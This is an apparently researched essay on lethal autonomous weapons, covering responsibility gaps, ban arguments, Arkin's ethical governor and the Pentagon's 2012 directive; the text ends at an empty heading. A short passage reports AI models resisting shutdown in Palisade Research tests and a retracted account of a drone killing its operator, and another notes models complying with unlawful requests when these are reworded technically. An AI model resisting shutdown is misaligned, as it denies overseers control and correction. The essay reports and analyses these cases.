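In those cases the crew had to keep up with what looked like an incoming missile. In an air campaign, commanders have more choice about the pace. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, wrote that xAI's Grok had enabled American forces to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war. That averages about one target every three minutes. Many people work on different targets at once, so the average does not measure how long anyone spent checking each one. The film does not suggest this kind of hurry, which people impose on themselves because the software makes it possible.

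No American weapon is known to have resisted being shut down, as Skynet does, although one could have done so in secret tests. The Fire Scout helicopter that strayed towards Washington in 2010 did nothing to stop its operators from regaining control. The best-known story of a drone turning on its operator came from an Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, in 2023. He appeared to describe a simulation in which a drone killed the operator who kept calling off its attacks, but later said he had misspoken and had meant a thought experiment.

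The closer cases involve software without weapons, such as the OpenAI models that resisted shutdown in Palisade Research's tests. They make this part of the Skynet plot less fanciful than it seemed in 2009. Whether a weapon would ever resist shutdown depends on the software that controls it. A Phalanx follows fixed rules and cannot form a plan against its crew.

Skynet's hostile intent has no real counterpart, since none of the machines that failed had aims of its own. Bareis and Bächle describe weapons completely beyond human control as largely "a conceptual possibility" rather than a military reality.

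Many Americans seem to recognise the difference between AI that turns against people and people who use AI to do harm. In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll on AI, 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but people were much more worried about others using AI to do harm. The Skynet story does little to explain that second danger, because it is about a machine that stops obeying, while a weapon that obeys a reckless or murderous commander is working as designed.

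## What were the first arguments for keeping a human in control?

Between 2004 and 2013, a few academics made most of the first arguments for keeping a human in control. They argued that somebody must answer for each death in war, that autonomous weapons would spread and make wars easier to start, and that only a person should decide to kill. None of these arguments depends on a self-aware machine like Skynet, and the best known might not apply to one.

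Duck of Minerva's *Robot Soldiers v. Autonomous Weapons* (2008) reports that by October of that year researchers and bloggers were asking whether machines could choose targets ethically, who would take the blame for mistakes, and whether leaders who risked no soldiers would try less hard to settle conflicts peacefully.

### Who answers for a robot's war crime?

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, trace the phrase "responsibility gap" to a 2004 article by Matthias. The phrase refers to the claim that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that using such weapons would therefore be unethical.

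Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, was worried about future machines that would act on something like their own beliefs and goals, learn from experience and so become hard to predict. He was not worried about weapons like the Phalanx gun or a missile that homes in on radars. He thought "fire and forget" weapons raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. The Pentagon's definition covers a much wider class of weapons than the one that concerned Sparrow.

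Sparrow starts from the premise that an army fights justly only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes. He considers this the least respect that soldiers owe an enemy, and thinks that without it they would be treating the enemy "like vermin". He adds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why, and that courts cannot prosecute a war crime if they cannot identify anyone responsible. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in any war, but he objects to weapons that by their nature usually leave nobody responsible.

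Sparrow then imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misunderstood its orders. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that killing them would frighten other soldiers. A pilot who did this would face war crimes charges, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when there is no pilot.

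The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyers took on the risk. And if the aircraft has learned from experience, its decisions may depend more on what it learned than on the original program. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

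It makes even less sense to hold the aircraft itself responsible. Sparrow argues that we can only hold someone responsible if we could punish them, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could dismantle the aircraft, but it is hard to see this as suffering that would satisfy a victim's family. Sparrow thinks a machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person. It could be held responsible for its own actions, so Sparrow's problem concerns machines that are intelligent enough to act outside human control but not enough like people to be blamed. But the owners of a machine that was a moral person would have to mourn its destruction as they would a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of building it to spare soldiers.

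### Can the commander accept the risk?

The officer who sent the aircraft is the best candidate to hold responsible for the deaths it causes. Armies already treat artillery this way. An artillery commander knows that some shells may land off target, accepts that risk by ordering gunners to fire, and remains responsible for whoever dies. According to Sparrow, military forces prefer to treat autonomous weapons the same way.

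Sparrow replies that the comparison works only if autonomy just means unpredictability. People want autonomous weapons because the weapons can choose targets, which a stray shell cannot do. The more the machine makes the choice, the less the officer's orders determine it, and at some point punishing him becomes unfair. An army that still punishes him treats its own officer unjustly to meet its duty to the enemy.

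He compares the aircraft to a child soldier. Children are too young to carry full responsibility for killing, but they make enough of their own decisions that their commander does not really control them. The argument does not depend on children being unreliable, since a child assassin might be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height.

A critic could answer that the officer is responsible for sending the aircraft even if he did not choose the bombing, just as someone who lets a tiger loose in a market is to blame even if he did not choose whom it bites. This seems right if the officer knew the aircraft was dangerous. It is less convincing if the aircraft had passed every test and had a better record than human pilots, because sending it was then not reckless. The surrendering soldiers would still be dead, and perhaps nobody would have done anything wrong.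 Sparrow's argument is strongest in this case, but no weapon in the wars after 2001 came close to fitting that description. Investigators traced the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 to more ordinary causes.

Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible, but propose a "blank check", in which a person of high enough standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. That person's consent makes the punishment less unfair, but it may not satisfy the victims' relatives, who would see a volunteer punished for a decision he did not make.

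In the interview *Military Robots and Just War Theory* (2010), Peter Asaro, an American philosopher of technology, is less worried about the simplest cases. He considers a commander who sends robots to destroy a target that he could have hit with a missile. If the target turns out to be a school and the commander takes the blame as he would for a missile strike, Asaro thinks the use of robots makes little difference. The danger is that people will excuse the commander because he relied on a safety mechanism that was supposed to stop the robots from killing children.

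Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, disputed the premise that an individual must be responsible. In a passage quoted in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012), they write that trials after the event are only one of many ways to make armies obey the law, and that insisting on them could block machines that would harm fewer civilians. Noel Sharkey, the Sheffield professor who campaigned for arms control, replied that many more civilians could be in danger without accountability to enforce the law. Neither side had much evidence, because nobody had compared armies with and without such weapons. Sparrow also answers that the duty to the dead does not depend on how many others the machine saves.

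A simple solution would be to have a person approve every attack. In 2002 Sparrow emailed the manager of Future Combat Systems, the Army's plan for a partly robotic force, who was quick to insist that a person would. Sparrow thought human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but he expected battles to become too fast for people and enemies to attack the radio links that approval depends on. He also pointed out that a pilot who relies on a computer to label aircraft as friend or foe may not be fully responsible for shooting at the wrong one. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado was in much the same position.

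### The arms race

In a speech in London in February 2008, which Times Higher Education reported, Sharkey said that robot parts were becoming so cheap that amateurs could build autonomous weapons without much skill. He feared that terrorists would adopt them. In the winter 2008 newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British group, he wrote that South Korea and Israel already had armed robots guarding their borders, and listed China, India, Russia, Singapore and Britain among the countries using more military robots. He expected the change to come piecemeal, with little warning, and to be hard to stop.

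By 2012 Sharkey had counted more than fifty states that had military robots or were developing them. He argued that if one country gained a large advantage from autonomous weapons, an opponent in danger of losing a war would use them too, whether or not the weapons could tell soldiers from civilians. He compared this to the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The court could not decide whether using them would be illegal when a state's survival was at stake, and Sharkey thought governments would find it even easier to excuse using robots.

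Existing controls did little to prevent this. Sharkey cited the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among 34 countries to limit exports of missiles and of drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. It does not restrict how owners use the drones. He added that in September 2012 the Pentagon announced guidelines that would allow 66 countries to buy American unmanned aircraft.

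Anderson and Waxman drew the opposite conclusion from much the same forecast. They thought that autonomous weapons would inevitably arrive in small steps, and that this made a treaty against them unworkable. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, replied that no technology is inevitable, and that inventing something does not mean everyone will adopt it. Electric cars had existed for a century without replacing petrol ones. He thought the small steps were a reason to draw a line early, because each one might look acceptable even if the final result did not.

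Asaro and Sharkey both pointed to the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions as models. The United States, Russia and China had refused to join, but Sharkey thought there had been little substantial use of either weapon since. But Russia has mined large parts of Ukraine since 2022, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left the mine treaty because they fear a Russian attack.

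In the 2010 interview, Asaro himself had given a reason to doubt the comparison with mines. He said that politicians could ban mines without giving up much, because mines had limited uses and hardly changed the balance of power. Supporters of autonomous weapons expect these weapons to change it a great deal. A ban on them would also be difficult to check, because a change of software alone could remove a drone's need for a person's approval.

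Asaro's case for a ban did not depend on everyone obeying it. He thought a treaty would slow the large arms companies by shrinking the market. He also thought terrorists would find it much harder to develop the weapons themselves than to copy or obtain what armies already had. This argument is more modest, and easier to defend, than the claim that a treaty would prevent an arms race.

### Would wars become easier to start?

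Sharkey and Asaro also feared that governments would go to war more readily if they had fewer of their own soldiers to lose. Asaro's example was the American drone campaign in Pakistan, a country with which the United States was not at war. He argued that without drones, the government would have had to get Pakistan's open consent, extend the Afghan war across the border, or risk pilots and commandos in secret raids. Sharkey (2012), in *Killing Made Easy*, described robots as the latest in a long history of weapons, from stones and bows to aerial bombing, that let people kill from further and further away.

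The main problem with this argument is that it applies to far more than autonomous weapons. People controlled the drones over Pakistan and chose their targets. Cruise missiles, body armour and better field hospitals also reduce casualties for the side that has them, and few people would expose soldiers to more danger just to make their leaders cautious. Asaro accepts that keeping soldiers safe is good, but he thinks the risk moves to civilians. The argument is still more an objection to remote warfare than a reason for a person to approve each shot.

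Two of Asaro's other points apply more directly to autonomy. First, machines that can open fire by themselves might start or widen a war that no political leader wanted. He compared this to 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs sped up a fall of about 1,000 points, or 9 per cent, in the Dow Jones share index. Rival armies could hardly test their weapons against each other, so they might discover how the weapons react to one another only during a crisis.

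Asaro also worried about who would command robot armies. A dictator normally needs many people to carry out a massacre, and some may refuse. With robots, a small group could control a larger population or commit genocide with fewer human collaborators. Asaro credited the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the view that robot armies might for this reason be more insidious than atomic weapons. The danger would be greater if the robots reliably followed orders.

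### Must a person make the decision?

Asaro's central argument in 2012 was that people have a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force. He treated whether a machine should make such decisions as a separate question from how well it could make them, so a machine that made fewer mistakes than a soldier would not change his answer about whether it should decide.

Asaro's reasoning is partly legal. The rules of war need interpretation, and their drafters assumed that humans would do it. The rules require soldiers to consider the lives an attack may take, and Asaro thinks this involves more than reaching the right result. He also draws on the right to due process, which he sees as the right to have people question whether a rule fits a particular case. Finally, authority in an army passes from one responsible person to another, and each must supervise the next. A machine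 cannot take on responsibility, so Asaro concludes that nobody can delegate this authority to it.

Asaro applies this to the Air Force's "kill chain", the six steps of finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. He calls a weapon autonomous if it carries out either the targeting or the engaging without direct human control. But he doesn't think having a human in the loop is enough, because a poorly trained person who has to approve a list of targets by pressing a button may be "no better than an automaton". He wants the person to have time to think, suitable training, good information and real responsibility for the result, and he thinks it is unethical to design a system that denies people these things.

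Anderson and Waxman answered that this objection "stops with a moral principle that one either accepts or does not". Asaro tried to show that the principle is already part of the law. His evidence is suggestive, but the Geneva Conventions were written for human soldiers because there were no others, and this does not prove that they were meant to exclude machines. The comparison with due process is also strained, because a soldier in battle may lawfully shoot an enemy without a hearing, and artillery crews often kill people whom nobody has considered individually.

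The more practical objection is that requiring a person to decide could lead to more civilian deaths if a machine were better at sparing civilians. In that case, Asaro would let the machine advise the person. This would probably work when officers have hours to plan an attack, and it would keep most of the benefit, but it works badly against a missile that will arrive in seconds. Asaro allowed that negotiators might exempt missile defences from a treaty, which suggests that even he accepted exceptions to the principle.

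Asaro was much less willing to make an exception for nuclear weapons. Supporters of President Reagan's missile-defence project had argued that people would react too slowly to a nuclear attack, so both the defence and the retaliation should be automatic. Asaro answered that such an attack may be much less likely than a malfunction. To use invented figures, if the chance of an attack in any year is one in 10,000 and the chance of the system launching by mistake is one in 1,000, the system is ten times as likely to start a nuclear war as to respond to one. This is also the best argument against giving a system like Skynet control of a country's missiles, and it holds even if the only danger is an ordinary fault.

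### The dignity of the person killed

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, brought the argument about dignity to the United Nations in 2013, as its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. The argument concerns how the target is treated, regardless of whether the attack is lawful or accurate. A machine that kills someone has only matched sensor data to a pattern. It cannot understand what a life is worth or decide to show mercy. Heyns (2017) later argued that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy in the use of force. Human Rights Watch has similarly argued that such weapons reduce people to data points.

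The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes Heyns, who called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". The argument seems stronger for policing than for war. Police normally have to try to arrest a suspect, who can surrender or explain himself, whereas soldiers may shoot at enemy soldiers without warning.

Critics object that killing with ordinary weapons is no more respectful. Bombing a man from 30,000 feet does not obviously recognise his worth. Amanda Sharkey (2018) opposes relying on dignity alone, because the concept is ambiguous and other weapons also violate it. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, rebuilt his own case around respect for the enemy, though he conceded that its foundations were weaker than many opponents of the weapons had claimed. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) argues that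 the difference between these weapons and accepted ones is an illusion.

Defenders of the argument can say that a bomber crew, or the officers who sent it, could at least have considered the people below and held back. But many crews have never had that chance, so the argument may also count against some existing methods of war. That makes it less useful for a treaty about autonomous weapons, though not necessarily wrong.

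### From four academics to a call for a ban

Asaro, Sharkey, Sparrow and Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who worked on arms control, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in September 2009, a few months after the Air Force completed its plan for aircraft that might one day attack on their own. In their mission statement, which Asaro reprints, they called on governments to urgently start discussing arms control for military robots. They proposed that the discussion include a ban on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous unmanned systems, because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people."

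The principle also had political appeal. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay on ICRAC's site, describes an earlier proposal to build a treaty around the principle that "machines shall not decide to kill". Nearly everyone found the idea of machines making this decision abhorrent, and the essay suggests that this feeling could be the "engine" of a global movement.

In November 2012, the month the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*. It called on governments to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons by treaty and in their own laws. It also urged governments to review relevant technology from the earliest stages of development, and roboticists to adopt a code of conduct. Its definition of fully autonomous weapons included those supervised by a person with too little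 control to make a difference. It described Phalanx as a step towards such weapons. The following year, Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

In 2013 Heyns asked for less, recommending that each country adopt a moratorium until governments had agreed on an international framework. Governments could accept this without settling whether the weapons were wrong in principle. But a temporary measure is hard to reconcile with the argument about dignity, which gives no reason to expect that the weapons will ever become acceptable.

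### Which objections could better technology answer?

| Objection | Could better technology answer it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Machines cannot tell civilians from fighters | Possibly | Engineers may improve sensors and software |
| Responsibility gap | Mostly not | A machine that decides more for itself is further from anyone's control |
| Arms race and spread | No | Better and cheaper weapons attract more buyers |
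| Easier recourse to war | No | Reliable robots put even fewer soldiers at risk |
| Accidental escalation | In part | Testing removes some faults, but rivals cannot test their systems together |
| A person must decide to kill | No | The objection applies however well the machine performs |
| Dignity | No | An accurate machine still cannot understand what it is doing |

At first, Sharkey relied on an objection that better technology might overcome. He doubted that a robot could tell a weapon from an ice cream that a child was holding out to it. According to Scientific American, he proposed a global ban until autonomous weapons could comply with the rules of war. By 2012 he wanted a total ban on developing machines that select and attack people, although he still gave their technical failings as a main reason. Asaro said more clearly than Sharkey that he would oppose the machines even if they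 outperformed soldiers.

The objections that would still apply if the technology improved also have weaknesses. Those about killing and dignity rest on moral premises that some people reject, and those about arms races and wars depend on predictions about governments. The objection that the machines make mistakes has better evidence, since Patriot missiles had already killed three airmen, but it would no longer apply if engineers corrected the mistakes.

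## Could a robot follow the law of war better than a soldier?

Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin thought that engineers could correct robots' mistakes and that robots would eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers. If he is right, a ban on autonomous weapons could lead to more civilian deaths. His work was the main early argument against a ban. Machines have become much better at recognising objects, but nobody has yet shown that one can follow the law better than a soldier where fighters and civilians mix.

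Arkin proposed the research in 2006 and received $300,000 from the Army over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. He planned to survey soldiers, roboticists and policymakers about lethal robots, design a control system, and then build and test a prototype. In his 2007 report, whose abstract appears in MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* (2007), he proposed software to keep a robot's lethal actions within the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may fire. In the report's conclusion, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), he calls these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

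### What troops in Iraq told the Army

Arkin wanted to compare robots with soldiers as they really behave. His main evidence was *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), an Army survey of troops in Iraq and the first in its series to cover battlefield ethics. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between August and October 2006. The table combines results listed by Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, with others that Arkin reports in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*.

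| Statement | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| All noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| All noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture should be allowed if it saves a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Torture should be allowed to gather information about insurgents | 36% | 39% |
| I would risk my own safety to help a noncombatant in danger | 25% | 24% |
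| I would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |
| I would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| I faced ethical situations in which I did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About one in ten troops said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property when it was not necessary. Those who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or showed signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

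Major General Gale Pollock, the acting Army surgeon general, defended the troops, saying that it was normal to feel angry after seeing friends killed and that good leadership had kept them from acting on that anger (Wood 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). Her claim about leadership is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who said they had mistreated somebody or damaged property.

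The exact percentages are less certain than they look. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports that 44 per cent of the soldiers in the same survey would have reported a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, compared with 55 per cent in the table. The two figures must come from different ways of counting.

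The survey is also only indirect evidence for armed robots. It shows that many troops had ugly attitudes and that some kicked people or broke their belongings, but it did not measure how often they unlawfully shot anyone, which is the figure a robot would have to beat.

Soldiers can also improve with training. In the winter of 2007–08 a division in Iraq gave its troops ethics sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, in which their own leaders discussed clips from films such as *Platoon*. Warner and colleagues surveyed 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training and 421 afterwards. The share who said they had needlessly damaged property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent.

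Training may not explain all of this, because the study had no untrained comparison group, violence in Iraq was falling at the time, and the soldiers had just learned which answers their leaders wanted. But the sessions cost very little, so anyone proposing robots as a remedy for misconduct should compare them with trained soldiers, not the soldiers of 2006. The frequency and intensity of combat predicted misconduct better than anything else, which does favour Arkin, because training cannot remove combat from a war.

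### What a robot lacks

Arkin's best-known argument is that a robot does not need to defend itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car speeding towards him may have to shoot before he knows whether the driver is a bomber or a frightened civilian. A robot could wait, because its destruction would cost money but would not kill a soldier.

The argument that a robot can hold fire longer than a soldier is weaker when the robot has soldiers behind it to protect. Its owners may also want to protect an expensive machine, as Lin and colleagues pointed out. And a robot does not have to be autonomous to wait, because a person steering it from a safe distance can hold fire just as long.

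Arkin also argues that engineers can build robots without the anger and fear that lead soldiers to commit crimes. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) note in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that people still claim autonomous weapons would make war more humane. They add that drone pilots suffer from fatigue and distress, which slow their reactions and cause mistakes. This gives Arkin an answer to the point about remote control, since pilots can be distressed even when they are physically safe.

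However, a robot would lack pity as well as anger. Arkin himself cites a study from the Second World War in which only 15 per cent of the men interviewed had fired at the enemy, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Historians have since doubted the figures. If they are even roughly right, many soldiers are reluctant to kill, and a robot would not share that reluctance. A robot's lack of anger also would not stop a commander from using it for revenge.

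Another of Arkin's reasons is that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, while the ship's computer records showed it climbing. Software would probably have read the altitude correctly. In the Patriot shootdown of the Tornado, though, the crew relied on a computer that had misidentified the aircraft.

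Arkin also suggests that robots working alongside soldiers could record and report violations. Given how many troops told the Army they would not report a comrade, this might do some good, but an unarmed robot with a camera could do the same job.

Arkin writes that he is "convinced" robots can behave more ethically than soldiers, but also that it is "too early to tell" whether his own project will succeed. One of the "daunting problems" he lists is developing software that can tell a combatant from a noncombatant, and most of the other advantages depend on such software.

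### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's ethical governor is a software component that blocks a robot's lethal action unless coded legal rules permit it. He took the name from the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons that would carry it out. His team built a prototype for a simulated drone.

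1. **Evidence.** The governor turns data from the sensors and the mission plan into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". Each identification needs a degree of certainty that people set before the mission.
2. **Prohibitions.** It checks the statements against a list of forbidden attacks. Some come from the law of war and are meant to be hard to change, while others come from the orders for that mission. A single violated prohibition blocks the attack.
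3. **Obligations.** It then looks for a rule that requires the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If there is none, the drone holds fire.
4. **Collateral damage.** If the attack has passed so far, the software tries different weapons and release points, estimates the deaths and damage from each, and looks for the least harmful option that would still destroy the target. It compares the result with a limit that depends on the target's importance.
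5. **Override.** The operator can stop an attack that the governor would allow. The operator can also insist on one that it has blocked, and accepts responsibility for doing so.

The second and third steps amount to a short formula. If *f₁* to *fₘ* are the prohibitions, each true when the attack would violate it, and *o₁* to *oₙ* are the obligations, each true when it requires the attack, then the drone may fire only if

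(not *f₁* and … and not *fₘ*) and (*o₁* or … or *oₙ*).

The robot therefore may not attack a target just because it is lawful. This rule is stricter than the law of war, which allows soldiers to attack many targets that nobody has ordered them to attack. How much it restrains the robot depends on how officers write the obligations. An order to engage every enemy fighter in the zone would make the third step almost meaningless.

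The second override also weakens the governor, because an angry soldier can always ignore the software's warning and fire. Without the override, however, troops could not fire on an attacker whom the software had wrongly labelled a civilian. Arkin wanted a record of who had accepted responsibility, which might deter some abuse and would at least help with the responsibility gap.

Along with the governor, Arkin wanted the 2007 design to include a component modelled on guilt, which would restrict a robot's weapons after the robot had done more harm than expected. He thought imitating this emotion might be useful, even though he counted robots' lack of emotion as an advantage.

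### Fighters at a cemetery

In one of the team's tests, the simulated drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral. They are inside a zone where it may attack, and the software has identified them with enough certainty. The control software, which the team had set to attack every identified enemy, proposes to fire.

The governor produces several statements, including that the target is a gathering of fighters, that it is in the permitted zone and that it is near a cultural landmark. The team classed the cemetery as such a landmark. One prohibition applies when a target is identified and is close to a cultural landmark. Both conditions are met, so the governor blocks the attack at the second step and reports the reason, without going on to check the obligations or estimate the damage.

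American officers had faced almost the same choice in July 2006, when a Predator photographed about 190 suspected Taliban at a funeral in Afghanistan. They held fire because the group was in a cemetery. The governor's decision therefore matched theirs, which is reassuring about its logic but does not show that it would do better than they did.

The example also leaves out the mourners, who would probably include relatives who are not fighters. The rule that stopped the attack protects the graves, so it would not have applied if the same people had met in an empty field. The civilians' safety would then have depended on the software distinguishing them from the fighters, and in the test it had labelled the whole group as enemy soldiers.

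In a second test, the attack goes ahead. The drone finds a convoy with a hospital on one side, a crowded apartment building on the other and a parked taxi nearby. An order requires attacks on convoys, so the software looks for a place to drop a 500-pound bomb. It rejects a point where the blast would damage the hospital and chooses one that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. The governor permits this because the target is important enough to justify limited civilian harm.

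### Sharkey's objections

Noel Sharkey thought that a robot could not supply the information such a system needs. Its cameras and heat sensors might detect a person, but they could not reliably show whether that person was a civilian. A governor given false information at the first step will apply its rules to the wrong facts, even if it applies them perfectly.

Sharkey's next objection would apply even if the sensors were perfect. Programmers need a definition of "civilian" that they can turn into code, and the law does not give them one. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian essentially as anyone who is not a combatant. It adds that civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. A farmer digging by a road at night may be burying a bomb or repairing a ditch, and an observer cannot tell which without understanding his intent.

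Sharkey also divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is reducing the harm from an attack, by choosing a smaller bomb or a better angle, and software can help with it. The hard problem is deciding whether the target is worth the civilian deaths that remain, because there is no common unit for comparing a destroyed convoy with a dead taxi driver.

The prototype solves only the easy problem. People rate each target's importance from 1 to 5, and a table sets how much collateral damage the drone may cause at each level, such as "low" at level 2 and even "high" at level 5. The team made up these values for the demonstration, but an army would have to choose real ones. The officers who filled in the table would be making the judgment that the law requires without yet knowing who was in the taxi.

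Arkin accepted part of the first objection. He assumed for his design that machines would eventually distinguish targets accurately, and expected this to come from better sensors and faster use of information from many sources. Until then, a robot that was not certain enough could hold fire or move to get a better view. He also thought it unfair to demand perfection, since a robot that made fewer mistakes than soldiers would save lives.

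Arkin replied to the other two mainly by limiting what the robots would do. Under what he calls "bounded morality", a robot needs only the rules for its mission rather than the whole law of war. He wanted to use such robots beside soldiers in wars between states, for tasks like clearing buildings, fighting snipers or guarding a demilitarised zone, and to keep them out of counterinsurgency, where fighters live among civilians. He was also willing to support a moratorium until the machines could do as well as people.

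These limits answer much of Sharkey's case, but they also narrow Arkin's. His survey came from Iraq, the kind of war in which he would not use the robots. Some of the settings are also harder than they sound, because families hide in buildings during a battle and a person crossing a demilitarised zone may be a defector.

### What better perception has changed

Ordinary image-recognition software can now tell a weapon from an ice cream in a clear photograph, despite Sharkey's doubt that a robot could distinguish them. But clear images are rare in war, and the published military results are much less impressive.

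In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the Air Force described a test of an experimental program that recognised missiles. It did well on images like its training images, which showed a single missile from an oblique angle. On images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90 per cent. A governor that required 80 per cent certainty would have accepted most of those identifications. Arkin's safeguard of holding fire when uncertain works only if the machine measures its own uncertainty accurately.

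Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in an American airborne corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for the Pentagon's Maven software, whose accuracy could fall to 30 per cent in snow. AI has improved a great deal since then, so Maven's results don't show what the best systems can do in 2026. But identifying a tank is also far easier than identifying a civilian, which can require judging a person's intentions.

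Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have weakened Sharkey's second objection. They can apply a legal rule written in ordinary words to a described scene, so nobody has to define "civilian" in code. In 2025 John Mavi and colleagues gave eight models requests that openly violated the law of war, and most of the models refused. The models complied more often when the requests were in technical language or for computer code. The study tested whether models refuse obvious crimes, which is much easier than deciding whether a man by the road is a fighter.

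Language models also lack the main attraction of Arkin's governor, which was that a lawyer could read every rule in it and find the one that blocked the attack on the cemetery. A language model can give a reason for its answer, but the reason may not describe how it reached that answer, and a small change in wording may produce a different answer.

Better perception has done least to weaken the objection about proportionality. It can improve the estimate of how many people are in a building, which helps the officer decide, but it cannot determine how many deaths a target justifies. Experienced commanders disagree about that number, so testers have no agreed answers to score a machine against.

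No army is known to have published a fair test of Arkin's claim, which would put soldiers and machines through the same realistic situations and count both the civilians they shot and the attackers they failed to stop.

### A Ranger's mistake

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) is a first-hand account of human judgment in combat. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of Rangers, American light infantry, in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. They were 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight when intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was following his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

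Ramos concludes that a person should still make the decision in close combat on the ground. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. In a street, a figure at a window could be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. Ramos argues that soldiers infer intent from the surroundings, while a computer only compares patterns, and he does not think more data will enable it to do what soldiers do.

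Ramos's own story gives mixed support to that conclusion. Human judgment failed even though, by his account, he had elite troops, air support and good communications. He accepts that AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. That role is smaller than the one Arkin proposed and does not require giving a machine authority to fire.

The story doesn't support the case for Arkin's robot either. The mistake didn't come from anger or a wish for revenge. Ramos had several reports that agreed with each other but were wrong, much like the Patriot operators who shot down the Navy jet. A governor working from the same reports would probably have recorded that the target was identified, found no prohibition against attacking it, and allowed the shot. Ramos, unlike the software, could call his commander at once and say that the decision and the responsibility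 were his.

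## What did the Pentagon's 2012 directive require?

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued on 21 November 2012, required three senior officials to approve most kinds of lethal autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before troops received them. It also required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though people still disagree about what that phrase means. The directive did not ban lethal autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

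### Who wrote it and why

Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the directive in the office of the under secretary of defense for policy, and Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed it. In 2009 the Air Force had planned for aircraft that might one day attack on their own, if leaders first settled the legal and ethical questions. Three years later the armed forces still had no public, Pentagon-wide policy on which autonomous weapons they could build or whose permission they needed.

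The directive's stated purpose was to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks that hit people or things the operators had not meant to hit, or that did more collateral damage than the law of war allows. It lists possible causes of such failures, including human error, software errors, jamming, decoys, hacking and unexpected situations. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 fit this list well, but the list does not include a machine turning on its operators, as Skynet does.

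Mark Gubrud, a member of the arms-control committee ICRAC, suspected another motive. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), he thought the policy seemed calculated to pre-empt the argument of *Losing Humanity*, the call for a ban that Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic had published two days earlier. Two days is far too little time to write and approve a 15-page policy, but officials may have known the report was coming.

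### What the directive leaves out

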